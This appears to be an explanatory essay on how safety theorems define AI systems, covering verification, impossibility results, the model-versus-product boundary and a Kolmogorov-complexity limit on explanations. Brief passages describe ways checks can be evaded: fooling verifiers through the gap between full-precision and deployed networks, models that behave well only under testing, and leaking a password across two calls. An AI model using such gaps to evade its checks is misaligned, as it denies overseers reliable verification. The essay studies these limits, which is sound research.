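# Formal Definitions of AI Systems for Proving Safety Theorems

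## Why does a safety theorem need a definition of an AI system?

A safety theorem is a proven mathematical statement about whether AI systems can misbehave or whether anyone can tell in advance that they will. Some are guarantees, such as a proof that one neural network never gives a certain wrong answer on a certain range of inputs. Others are limits, such as a proof that no procedure can sort all safe programs from all unsafe ones. The subject grew out of formal verification, a branch of computer science in which engineers prove that hardware or software meets a written requirement in every case, including those that testing would miss. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) names Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use such proofs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several research programmes that try to guarantee that an AI system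 meets its requirement, or meets it with a probability that someone can justify.

A proof can only be about mathematical objects, so a safety theorem needs a mathematical definition of "AI system". The choice of definition can affect how hard a safety question is to answer, and whether any program can answer it at all. For example, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites work by Agarwal on whether a system has a given alignment property on all of its inputs. For feed-forward networks, in which data passes once from input to output, this question is NP-hard, which means that no known method answers it quickly in every case. For systems that can carry out any computation, the same question is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly in finite time for every case.

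### The parts of a theorem

Wing starts from the formal verification shorthand M ⊨ P, which means that a system M satisfies a property P. Engineers often add the system's environment, E, and write E, M ⊨ P. If M is a self-driving car, E is the traffic, roads and pedestrians. For a model that learned from data, Wing replaces E with D, a description of the data the model will encounter. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), the verifier also takes a system, an environment and a property. It returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together to produce a quantitative guarantee.

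All of this concerns one system at a time, but a theorem about AI in general needs a class of systems, the set of mathematical objects that its definition admits. So a safety theorem has four parts: a class of systems, a class of environments or inputs, a specification (a precise statement of which behaviour counts as safe), and a claim that relates the other three. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example. The class contains every program in a language that can express any computation. The input is the number 0. The specification is that the program never performs one forbidden operation, pictured as opening a safe. The claim is that no finite rulebook, with evidence a machine can check, passes all the safe programs and no others.

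Each part can fail to match what people care about. Seshia and his co-authors ask how to specify the module in a car that tells humans from other objects, and have no ready answer. They suggest specifying the whole car instead, for instance by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from everything while it moves. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a theorem-proving tool that returns a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A theorem can also describe the wrong system. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) misleads every sound verifier its authors knew of by exploiting the gap between the full-precision network that verifiers analyse and the network as it actually runs.

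### The vocabulary

A function assigns one output to each input. Doubling, for example, assigns 6 to 3. A program is a finite text that a computer can carry out. Different programs can calculate the same function, so "n + n" and "2 × n" both calculate doubling. A function is computable if some program calculates it, given unlimited time and memory. Doubling is computable, but no program can calculate the function that tells, for every program, whether it ever stops (the halting problem). *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) covers a very broad class of systems but is limited to computable functions, since whatever runs on a computer is computable.

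A chat model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The output distribution Q(y|x) gives the probability of each output y for an input x. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a model might assign "Paris" a probability of 0.98 and divide the remaining 0.02 among other continuations. A deterministic program is the special case in which one output has probability 1 for each input.

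A behavioural property, such as "never prints a password", depends only on what a system does, not on how its code is written. "Has at most 100 states", an example from *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), is not behavioural, and a program can check it by counting the states. Levine's CliqueBot, a game-playing program, also tests a non-behavioural property, because it cooperates only with opponents whose source code is identical to its own byte for byte. If a matching opponent's code is reformatted, CliqueBot stops cooperating with it, even though the opponent plays exactly as before.

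Researchers can choose what to count as behaviour. Pérez-Acle's observer sees a program's visible operations and answers but cannot measure time, so a fast program and a slow one with the same outputs are equivalent. Suzuki and Wang instead note that one can append a system's internal values to its output, so that a result about outputs also covers those values.

A checker is sound if it never passes an unsafe system and complete if it passes every safe one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by passing everything. Tools for neural networks can often return a third answer, "unknown". The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) counts a tool as complete only if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that is not there. Every method in the survey is sound, but many are incomplete.

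What the checker can see also matters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes black-box access as querying a system and observing its outputs, which anyone can do through a chat website. White-box access adds the system's inner workings, such as the weights, which a researcher can inspect by downloading an open model. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) further divides black-box testers into passive ones, which draw inputs at random from a fixed test distribution, and adaptive ones, which choose each input after seeing the earlier answers. The paper's white-box evaluator inspects the parameters but can also sample inputs from real deployment, so a comparison of its black-box and white-box results reflects both advantages.

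### Four small programs

How a theorem carries over to a different class depends on the kind of claim it makes. Four toy programs illustrate this. Each takes a whole number n from 1 to 10 and prints one number. The specification is that the program never prints 0.

| Program | What it prints | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | yes |
| Echo | n | yes |
| Zero | 0 | no |
| Trap | n, except 0 when n is 10 | no |

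The narrower class consists of One and Echo.

All four programs print a number between 0 and 10. Because this result covers every system in the set, it holds for One and Echo without further proof. It does not automatically extend to a larger set, because someone could add a fifth program that prints 11. Suzuki and Wang's main theorem likewise covers every system that fits their definition, so anyone who agrees that a particular chat model fits it must accept that their limit applies to that model.

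Now suppose a checker may run a program on the inputs 1 to 9 and must then answer "safe" or "unsafe". Echo and Trap print the same nine numbers, so the checker gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. No such checker is right about all four. This is a result about a general checker, and it carries up, since a checker that judged every program correctly would also judge these four correctly. It does not carry down. On One and Echo, a checker that always answers "safe" makes no mistakes. (Nor does the narrower class have to be all safe for this to work: a single run tells One from Zero.)

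*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses a one-line proof to extend an impossibility result from some agents to all of them. Its agents are language models coupled to a computer that runs whatever programs the model requests. An agent is total if its rule for choosing the next action always produces one. The paper first proves that no algorithm decides for every total agent whether it will request a dangerous program on a given input. The same holds for all agents, because an algorithm that worked for all of them would work for the total ones.

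Pérez-Acle's paper gives a case where an impossibility result for one class of programs does not hold for a narrower class. No procedure can correctly sort all programs with unlimited memory into safe and unsafe. If each program has at most m bits of state, a correct procedure exists. It runs the program for 2<sup>m</sup> steps, by which time the program has either broken the safety rule or begun to repeat itself. This is too slow to be practical for large m.

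An impossibility result for a broad class of systems does not automatically hold for a narrower class, but a new proof can sometimes establish it there. For example, the impossibility still holds when we consider only total agents, because that class still contains the hard cases.

The smallest class contains a single system, and for that system a correct checker always exists: it is either the program that always answers "safe" or the program that always answers "unsafe", though perhaps nobody knows which. So a theorem that no general checker exists does not, on its own, rule out a correct checker for one named chat model. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for one fixed finite system at one moment, but objects that a system that rewrites its own code becomes a different system, which the old version's certificate does not cover.

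What the checker can do matters as much as the class of systems. Anyone who reads the code can easily tell Echo from Trap, and a list with four entries would sort the whole toy class. A theorem showing that even checkers with full access to the code fail therefore needs an infinite class. Such a theorem is also more useful because it covers weaker checkers. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper may read the code, run it and take unlimited time, so a tester who sees only outputs cannot do better.

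The remaining kind of claim is that an example exists. The four programs include an unsafe one, Trap, so any wider class that includes Trap also contains an unsafe program. A narrower class might not, since the pair One and Echo contains no unsafe program. Similarly, the four include a safe program, Echo, but the pair Zero and Trap contains no safe program. The claim "every member is safe" is false exactly when the class has an unsafe member, so a guarantee of safety extends to narrower classes and a counterexample extends to wider ones.

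A proof that some system defeats a safety check doesn't show how common such systems are. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat their checkers, and found the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". Srivastava's bounds also establish only that some model in a class defeats the tester. The models they concern resemble Trap, which is harmless except on inputs that are rare in testing and common in use, like a car that was seldom tested in snow and then sold in a snowy region. Whether a given product is such a model is an empirical question.

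### Fixed and worst-case environments

Whether Trap is safe depends on its environment, which here means the numbers users send. If they only send numbers from 1 to 9, Trap never prints 0. If they are equally likely to send any number from 1 to 10, it prints 0 one time in ten. If one user always sends 10, it prints 0 every time. The first two environments are fixed before anyone looks at the program, whereas the third is the worst case, chosen with Trap in mind. One and Echo are safe in all three.

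Sets of environments follow the same rules as classes of systems. A guarantee proved for a set holds in every environment in it, and a failure in one environment disproves the guarantee for every set that contains it. Seshia and his co-authors explain that engineers therefore like to over-approximate, modeling an environment that can do more than the real one so that a proof for the model also covers the real environment. They expect this to backfire for a car in rush-hour traffic, because the model would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) warns that in some settings it may be impossible to provide a faithful and sufficiently precise model of the environment.

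Wing argues that nobody should try to prove a property of a learned model for all data distributions, because people build the model for the distributions that real phenomena produce. That seems right, but a guarantee for a fixed environment is only as reliable as the description of that environment, and Wing also asks how anyone can trust a description of data that nobody has seen yet.

The order in which the system and the environment are chosen also matters. Suppose a second program is like Trap but prints 0 only when n is 5. Each program fails on some input, but no single input makes both fail. "Every system fails in some environment" is therefore a weaker claim than "in some environment every system fails". If only the weaker claim holds, a designer who knows the environment in advance can avoid failure by choosing the right program.

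A theorem can also hold in every environment but be restrictive only in some. Suzuki and Wang's limit on explanations covers every probability distribution over inputs and desired outputs, and it doesn't require an adversary. But they point out that if the desired output is always a copy of the input, it is trivial to write a perfect system with a short and complete explanation.

### Why "more general" does not always mean "stronger"

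One theorem is stronger than another if it implies the other. A theorem about every system in a class is stronger when the class is wider. A theorem that no checker exists for a class, or that some system in the class has a given property, is stronger when the class is narrower. For example, Franco and Gershenson's result about total agents implies their result about all agents, although the second sounds more general. The builder of a restricted kind of system therefore learns very little from an impossibility proof for arbitrary programs until someone proves the same result for that kind.

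None of these rules helps when neither class contains the other. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models a single omniscient AI that deals with an attacker and a defender, and leaves AI with limited computation or information to future work. No existing chat model is omniscient, so applying the paper's results to one requires a separate argument.

A guarantee is stronger when it covers a wider class of programs, but a wider class may have fewer shared properties to guarantee. One and Echo are both safe, which is the property that matters. If the class also includes Zero and Trap, its members have in common only that they print numbers between 0 and 10. If it includes every program that accepts a number, they don't share even that property, because some of them never print anything.

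## How can one definition cover chat models, image generators and programs?

Suzuki and Wang cover chat models, image generators and programs with one definition by looking only at inputs and outputs. Informally, they define an AI system as an input-output relation on a computer that suits the task people want to solve. For a chat model, the input is the conversation history, joined into one string with tags, and the output is another string. For an image generator, the input is a prompt and the output is a list of whole numbers that give the pixel values. For a payroll program, the input is hours worked and the output is wages.

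The formal version, which they call a stochastic input-output AI ("stochastic" means partly random), drops the requirement that the relation suit a task. A useless program counts as an AI system, and so does the software in a pocket calculator. A theorem about every system in this class can therefore use only the properties that a chat model shares with a calculator, plus any conditions the theorem adds.

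### The definition step by step

Inputs and outputs must each come from a countable set, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. The set of all finite texts is countable, since one can list the one-character texts, then the two-character texts, and so on. The set of digital images is countable too. The set of real numbers is not, but no computer can print an arbitrary real number.

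The system is a pair of functions. Both take an input x and a finite sequence u of random numbers, each equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n − 1. If n is 2, each random number is a coin flip. The acceptance function determines whether the system has drawn enough random numbers. The main function, f, then calculates the output from x and u.

The system starts with an empty sequence. If the acceptance function returns "no", the system draws a random number, adds it to the end and checks again. When the function returns "yes", the system outputs f(u, x) and stops.

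Suppose a tiny greeting program flips coins and accepts three sequences:

| Accepted flips | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | hello |
| 10 | 1/4 | hey |
| 11 | 1/4 | hello |

If the first flip is 0, the program prints "hello" without flipping again. If it is 1, the program flips once more and the second flip decides the greeting. Two of the three sequences produce "hello", so its probability is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The probability of "hey" is 1/4. In general, a sequence of length |u| has probability n<sup>−|u|</sup>, which gives the formula for the output distribution:

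Q(y|x) = the sum of n<sup>−|u|</sup> over all accepted sequences u for which f(u, x) = y.

This formula works only if the accepted sequences are prefix-free, meaning that none of them is the beginning of another. Suppose the greeting program also accepted 01. It would never read the 1, because it stops as soon as it reads the 0. But the formula would still add 1/4 for 01, and the probabilities would total 5/4.

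The opposite problem arises if the program no longer accepts 11 and accepts nothing longer instead. It then flips coins forever one time in four, and the probabilities of its outputs total only 3/4. Suzuki and Wang rule this out with a stopping guarantee. For every input and margin of error, a program must be able to calculate a number of draws after which the chance that the system is still running is no larger than the margin. This is equivalent to requiring that the system stop with probability 1, because the acceptance function always gives an answer, so a program can add up the probabilities of longer and longer accepted sequences until the total is close enough to 1.

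The stopping guarantee also makes Q computable. To find the probability of "hello" to within 0.001, a program calculates how many draws are needed before the chance of still running is at most 0.001. It then tries every accepted sequence up to that length and adds up the probabilities of those that produce "hello". A real chat model would have far too many sequences to try, but a function can be computable no matter how long the calculation takes.

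Two further conditions concern the inputs that the system can handle. For these inputs, the main function must return an output for every accepted sequence. For all other inputs, it must return nothing. This lets the definition cover programs that sometimes run forever, because the inputs on which a program never stops don't count as inputs it can handle, even if nobody knows which inputs those are.

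### Why the functions must be computable

Limiting the definition to computable functions excludes no real AI system, since they all run on computers. Suzuki and Wang's other reason for the limit comes from their subject, whether an AI system can have a short and completely faithful explanation. An explanation is a finite text, so there are only countably many explanations, but there are uncountably many functions from texts to texts, too many to put in even an infinite list. If the definition admitted all of these functions, most would have no explanation of their own because there are too few texts. An impossibility theorem would then be trivially true because of functions that no computer can calculate.

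### How three kinds of system fit

A deterministic program needs no random numbers, so it accepts the empty sequence without drawing any. The empty sequence has length 0 and probability n<sup>0</sup> = 1. The toy program Echo, which prints whatever number it receives, therefore prints 7 with probability 1 when the input is 7.

A diffusion model, the kind of image generator that Suzuki and Wang consider, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. Such a model often uses the same number of random numbers for every prompt. If it uses 1,000, it accepts exactly the sequences of length 1,000. These are equally likely, so the probability of a picture is the fraction of them that produce it.

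A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses a fixed number of random numbers per token, but the number of tokens varies. The model stops when it produces a special end token or meets some other condition that a program can check. Whether it stops depends only on the input and the random numbers used so far, so the acceptance function can check this too. The function accepts a sequence of random numbers only if the stopping condition is first met at the end of that sequence, which makes the accepted sequences prefix-free.

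The stopping guarantee usually holds for language models because developers set a maximum output length. If a model draws one random number per token and can write at most 1,000 tokens, it stops after at most 1,000 draws. Without a maximum, a model with some chance of repeating the same phrase forever would not satisfy the definition.

Computers mostly use pseudo-random numbers, which come from a formula and only look random. Suzuki and Wang define Q as if the numbers were truly random, and how much this matters depends on the guarantee. If Q gives a forbidden output a probability of exactly 0, no accepted sequence leads to that output, so even a bad generator can't cause it. But if Q gives it a probability of one in a million, a bad generator might cause it much more often than that.

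### Simpler definitions

The simplest alternative is a fixed function with no random numbers. It suits Echo and a chat model that always picks the most probable next token. One can also put a random system into this form by treating its random numbers as part of the input. The greeting program then becomes a fixed function of the flips. But that function doesn't specify how likely each sequence of flips is. It is enough to show that the greeting program violates "never prints hey", but not that it satisfies "prints hey at most 30% of the time".

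Another option is to define a language model by its next-token probabilities and multiply them to get the probability of a whole reply. Suppose a model always starts with "he" and then continues with "llo" with probability 3/4 or "y" with probability 1/4. This model has the same output distribution as the greeting program. Defining a model this way is closer to how a language model works, and it makes Q(y|x) easy to calculate for any reply. However, it doesn't describe how diffusion models work.

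It also fits poorly when software checks a complete reply and asks for another. Suppose the greeting program discards every "hey" and starts again. It then accepts the flip sequences 0, 11, 100, 1011, 10100 and so on without end. The number of flips has no maximum, but the chance that the program is still running after k attempts is 1/4<sup>k</sup>, so the stopping guarantee holds. The program always eventually prints "hello". One could still describe this with next-token probabilities by giving "llo" a probability of 1, but the underlying model calculates 3/4 for it.

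Other researchers define an AI system as something that solves tasks and may decline to answer. Levine describes a system that receives some hypotheses and a proposed inequality and must return either a machine-checkable proof or the word "unknown". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, also let a system abstain on any input, and call it accurate if it never makes a false claim. Suzuki and Wang's definition treats "unknown" like any other string and does not distinguish false claims from true ones, so defining a task solver also requires a rule for which answers are correct.

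Panigrahy and Sharan use this extra structure to prove that a system can't be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. By "trusted" they mean that people assume the system is accurate, and by "human-level reasoning" that it always matches or exceeds human ability. Accuracy alone is easy to achieve, since a system that always abstains never makes a false claim. But for any system that is both accurate and trusted, there are tasks that a human can easily and provably solve and the system can't. The output distribution Q isn't enough to state this result, because trust depends on what people assume about the system. Two identical copies of a program have the same Q even if people trust only one of them.

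### Adding internal values to the output

Q describes only outputs, but Suzuki and Wang note that one can append a system's internal values to them. The enlarged outputs can distinguish programs that the ordinary outputs don't. For example, compare the greeting program with a second program that always flips twice, prints "hey" after 10 and prints "hello" after anything else. Both print "hello" with probability 3/4, so they have the same Q. If each program also prints its flips, the first prints "hello, 0" half the time, whereas the second never does.

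For a language model, the internal values could include the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network calculates for each token. Attaching them doesn't explain what they mean, so a specification such as "never plans to deceive the user" would still need a rule for identifying deceptive plans from billions of numbers.

### What the definition leaves out

Q doesn't include running time. Of two systems with the same Q, one might take a second to answer and the other a century, so the requirement that a car brake within a tenth of a second can't be stated in terms of Q. Suzuki and Wang list this as a limitation of their work and point out that language models and diffusion models use the same parameters many times, so their running time is even larger than their number of parameters.

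The definition also includes no memory that lasts between calls. This doesn't matter for an ordinary chat, because the input contains the whole conversation. For a product that remembers earlier conversations, one can add the stored memory to the input and the updated memory to the output. Each call then fits the definition, but some safety properties involve several calls. Suppose an assistant reveals half of a password on Monday and the other half on Tuesday. Neither reply contains the whole password, so checking each reply separately against a specification would not detect the leak.

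Weight updates raise a similar issue, since f stays the same. One could treat the weights as another kind of memory, but each update calls for a new check. Gumbau Mezquita argues that for general systems that modify themselves, no algorithm can extend the old check to cover every change. Adding a second general system as a supervisor doesn't help, because the supervisor would need checking too. He also says it is an empirical question whether a particular deployed system ever changes in a way that defeats its verifier. For a product whose weights stay fixed between releases, the more immediate task is to repeat the check at each release.

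The definition can cover tools whose behaviour is fixed. If a chat model uses a calculator, for example, the calculator can be part of f. A live web search does not fit as directly, because the same question and the same random numbers can lead to different answers on different days. One solution is to end the call whenever the model requests a search and put the results into the next input. The definition then covers each step, but not where the search results come from. Describing their source requires a model of the environment, as in the definitions of agents that act over time.

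The definition also leaves out effects on the world, because an output is only a string or a list of numbers. The text "delete all files" is harmless in a chat window but may be disastrous if software runs it as a command. Q is the same in both cases. A specification can forbid the text, but any damage it does depends on what receives it.

Suzuki and Wang's definition also omits the physical machine. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) cite a distinction from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook between an agent function, which is abstract mathematics, and an agent program, which runs on a physical system. They criticise an influential 2019 definition by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, for mixing the two. Under that definition, a self-driving car consists of physical parts, such as a radar and an engine, and an abstract mapping between them.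 The computer that carries out the mapping is left out. Suzuki and Wang's definition avoids this mixture by being consistently abstract, but a proof about f applies to a real device only if the device calculates f, which faulty memory or different rounding can prevent.

### Is the system the model or the whole product?

Writing down f requires deciding where the system begins and ends. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the line between an AI model and an AI system was often unclear. They propose that for today's neural networks, a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture that determines how to use them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

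| Component | Part of the model? | How it affects the product's output |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes | determine the scores for possible next tokens |
| Fine-tuning adapter (a small set of extra trained weights) | yes | changes those scores |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | no | adds text to every input |
| Temperature (how strongly to favour likely tokens) | no | changes the probabilities obtained from the scores |
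| Document database | no | adds retrieved text to the input |
| Input or output filter | sometimes | changes or blocks text |

Sun and colleagues' test sometimes counts a filter as part of the model if it has trained parameters, but when discussing European law they treat output filters as part of the system. Someone proving a theorem can avoid this ambiguity by listing the components that f includes.

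The boundary can determine whether the system is random. A language model's network turns a text into a score for each possible next token, which need not involve any randomness, and a separate step then uses the scores to draw a token at random. If f includes only the network, it is a deterministic function from texts to lists of scores, but if it also includes the random draw, it produces replies with various probabilities.

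Those probabilities depend on the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model continues "he" with "llo" with probability 3/4 and with "y" with probability 1/4. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them to total 1, which gives 9/10 and 1/10. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "llo" approaches 1. A specification that allows "hey" at most 20% of the time therefore fails at temperature 1 and holds at temperature 1/2, even though the weights are the same.

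A system prompt, by contrast, restricts the model to some of its possible inputs. If a product puts the text s before every user's message x and changes nothing else, its response to x is the model's response to s followed by x. A guarantee that covers the model on all inputs therefore covers the product, whatever the system prompt, but a guarantee for the product doesn't cover the model or a product with a different prompt. If the product also changes the model's output, the model's guarantee may not cover the product. For example, a proof that the model never writes a certain French insult doesn't rule out that insult in a product that translates the model's replies into French.

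A similar distinction was central to a court case in Shanghai. In September 2025, according to Sun and colleagues, a court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the model could already produce sexual content and that their app merely exposed this ability. The court looked instead at how they had changed the system prompt, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction. In terms of functions, the two positions are compatible because the model may give sexual replies to some inputs, while the app makes such inputs routine. A proof that the model can produce these replies would not establish how often the app does.

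The algorithm and the full product of Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, have different types of output. The algorithm turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. The product compares that list with a database built from more than 50 billion images and finds matches. A legal settlement in the United States restricted access to the database but did not restrict the algorithm. A theorem about the algorithm would cover the lists of numbers but not the matches, which were the subject of the privacy complaint.

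The terms "model card" and "system card" don't establish which function a company has tested. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but "system cards" from GPT-4 onwards, as products came to include more than the bare model. But Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering.

It is also unclear when a modified model becomes a new one. European Commission guidelines suggest that it may do so when the modification uses a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Sun and colleagues doubt that computing power is the right measure, since a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safety behaviour while a much larger update may change little. Suzuki and Wang's definition is stricter, because changing even one output probability produces a different Q. This is the right rule for a proof,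 though it would be a poor way to decide when a company needs to file new paperwork. If a developer edits the system prompt, any proof about the old product needs to be rechecked, even though the model is the same.

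## What limit on explanation holds for every such system?

Suzuki and Wang's main theorem gives a minimum length for any explanation that identifies a system's behaviour exactly. Such an explanation has to determine every probability in the output distribution Q, which takes a lot of information. The theorem applies to every system in the class, whether the explanation is in English, mathematical notation or code. Earlier limits that they review apply only to particular kinds of explanation, such as decision trees or scores for each input feature.

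They call the result a quadrilemma because four conditions can't all hold: the task is complex, the system does it well, people can understand the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful to the system's behaviour. Giving up one condition makes the other three easy to meet. A system that answers "hello" to everything has a short and complete explanation, but it does most tasks badly. The code and weights of an openly published model explain it completely, but nobody can read them. Even a small model with 7 billion parameters has 56 billion bits of weights at 8 bits each, while someone who read English day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits a year.

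### Complexity, log perplexity and complete faithfulness

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the text and stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of 10,000 ones in a row, which a short loop can print. The first 10,000 binary digits of π also have a short program, even though they look random. Most texts have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than texts. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity of any text by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages.

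Suzuki and Wang use a conditional version, C(y|x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints the reply y when given the prompt x as input. If a prompt contains a long poem and asks the system to repeat it, C(y|x) is small no matter how complex the poem is.

The log perplexity of a reply y to an input x is −log Q(y|x), with logarithms to base 2. It is 0 bits if the system is certain to give the reply, 3 bits if the probability is 1/8, and infinite if the system never gives it. If a model gives each of the 1,000 tokens in a reply a probability of 1/4, the log perplexity of the reply is 2,000 bits. Suzuki and Wang count a system as good if the replies people want have a low log perplexity on average. This measures how well the system predicts those replies, which can differ from how useful it is. Suppose a user would be happy with any of a thousand poems and a system always prints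 the same one. The user is satisfied, but the other 999 poems have infinite log perplexity, so the system gets the worst possible score.

An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed interpretation program can use it to calculate every probability in the output distribution to any precision. For the greeting program, "hello 3/4, hey 1/4" is a completely faithful explanation. The interpretation program must be fixed in advance, because otherwise one could hide a model's weights inside it and offer the model's name as a complete explanation. A local explanation covers the system's behaviour on one prompt, and a global explanation covers all prompts.

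### The inequality

Let ℓ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what a system does with the prompt x. Then for every reply y,

−log Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

The constant c depends on the programming language and the interpretation program, but is the same for every system, prompt and reply. It is negative, so it weakens the bound. Suzuki and Wang calculate ℓ by multiplying the number of characters by the most bits any character needs, which is 7 for plain English characters.

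If a reply has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model gives it a log perplexity of 2,000 bits, the explanation must supply roughly the other 8,000 bits. The logarithmic term reduces this by 26 bits, and c reduces it by an unknown amount. If we ignore c, the explanation needs at least 1,140 characters, or about 200 English words.

The theorem also has an averaged form, which holds for any distribution of prompts and replies. If replies are complex on average and the system predicts them well, its explanations must be long on average. Repetition can't make these long explanations easy to understand. For example, "01" repeated a million times is easy to understand, but a one-line program generates it. An explanation that repetitive could likewise be replaced by a short one, which the theorem rules out.

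### Why the inequality holds

The proof turns an explanation into a program that prints the reply. It assigns each possible reply a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to the reply's probability. For the greeting program, "hello" gets the segment from 0 to 3/4 and "hey" gets the rest. The code for a reply has enough binary digits that every number starting with them lies in the reply's segment. The code 0 works for "hello", since it covers the numbers from 0 to 1/2, and 11 works for "hey". Likely replies have long segments and therefore short codes. With this method, called Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, a reply needs at most −log Q(y|x) + 4 bits.

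A completely faithful explanation makes it possible to calculate Q, and anyone who can calculate Q can redraw the segments and look up the reply from its code. So a program can print y from x if it contains the explanation, the code for y and some fixed instructions for decoding. It also needs a marker to show where the explanation ends and the code begins, which takes about 2 log(ℓ + 1) bits. The shortest program that prints y from x can't be longer than this one, which gives the inequality.

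If the reply in the example had a complete explanation of 5,000 bits, adding the 2,000-bit code would produce a program of about 7,000 bits. But the shortest program for that reply has 10,000 bits, so (again ignoring c) no complete explanation that short exists.

### Random replies and memorised replies

A complex reply can have a short explanation. If the task is to produce 10,000 fresh coin flips, almost every result has a complexity of about 10,000 bits. The best possible system gives each result a probability of 2<sup>−10,000</sup>, so the log perplexity is also 10,000 bits, which leaves nothing for the explanation to supply. "Prints 10,000 fair coin flips" is a complete explanation. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes a similar distinction from Rissanen, who divides a description into "interesting" bits that specify a set and noise bits that pick out one member of it, as all the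 coin flips do here.

Suppose someone flipped a coin 10,000 times last year and the task is to recite the results. A good system gives this one sequence a probability of 1, so its log perplexity is 0, and the explanation needs about 10,000 bits because it in effect has to contain the sequence.

Suzuki and Wang use an example like this to show that expected complexity can exceed entropy by any amount. The entropy of an environment is the lowest expected log perplexity that any system can achieve in it, which is 0 for the recital. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) makes the same point about a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, even if both messages are extremely complex. The theorem would be useless if it used entropy instead of complexity. Expected log perplexity is never below entropy, so even an explanation of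 length 0 would satisfy the inequality.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) shows that if a program can calculate the environment's distribution P, expected complexity exceeds entropy by at most the length of the shortest such program, plus a constant. The averaged theorem therefore can't require explanations much longer than that program, which is tiny for fresh coin flips and about 10,000 bits long for the recital.

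Suzuki and Wang prove that the complexity of P itself is the wrong measure of how hard an environment is. An explanation shorter than the shortest program for P can't describe a system that matches P exactly, but it can describe one that comes extremely close.

In a numerical example of their construction, a simple distribution q gives a certain patternless text of 10,000 bits a probability of 2<sup>−20,000</sup>. The environment's distribution P is the same as q, except that it moves a probability of one trillionth from the most common text to the patternless one. Any program for P can be used to find the patternless text, by comparing P with q text by text until P is larger. So P has a complexity of about 10,000 bits. But a system that follows q has a short explanation, and its expected log perplexity is only about 20 billionths of a bit above the minimum. The average complexity of the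 replies also hardly changes, because the patternless text almost never appears. This is why Suzuki and Wang use the average.

### How long must an explanation be?

For a single prompt, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the reply. A program can print any text by quoting it, so a text's complexity exceeds its length by at most a constant. In the example, a reply with a complexity of 10,000 bits has at least about 1,400 characters, so it is longer than the required explanation. If the system is deterministic, the reply is almost a complete explanation of what the system does with that prompt.

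The constant c could remove even this requirement. In Suzuki and Wang's proof, c lowers the bound by at least three times the length of the interpretation program. They give a formula for c but no numerical value. The interpretation program can be small if explanations are written in a programming language, but to interpret ordinary English it might have to be a language model, with billions of bits of weights. The bound for one reply would then be negative. If the interpreter were the same model as the system, "it replies as you would" might count as a complete explanation.

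A global explanation must be at least as long as each local one, up to a constant, because adding the prompt to a global explanation makes it a local one. This alone gives a bound of only about the length of one reply. Applying the proof to many prompts at once gives a larger bound, but that derivation is not in the paper.

Take m prompts and one reply to each. A single copy of the global explanation is enough to calculate Q for all of them. Treat the list of replies as one long output whose probability is the product of the separate probabilities. The code for the list then has at most S + 4 bits, where S is the sum of the log perplexities. The explanation, the code and fixed instructions together form a program for the whole list, so

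ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>m</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>m</sub>) − S + c′,

where ℓ is now the length of the global explanation and c′ does not depend on m.

Suppose 1,000 replies like the one in the example have nothing in common. Their combined complexity is about 10 million bits and S is 2 million, so the explanation needs about 8 million bits, which is roughly 200,000 words or 14 hours of reading. For a million such replies, it needs about 10 billion bits, which would take two years to read nonstop. If the replies repeat the same facts, their combined complexity grows more slowly.

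The growth must also eventually stop, because the system's code and weights are already a complete explanation. If a model has 56 billion bits of weights, its replies can each add 8,000 bits for only about 7 million prompts.

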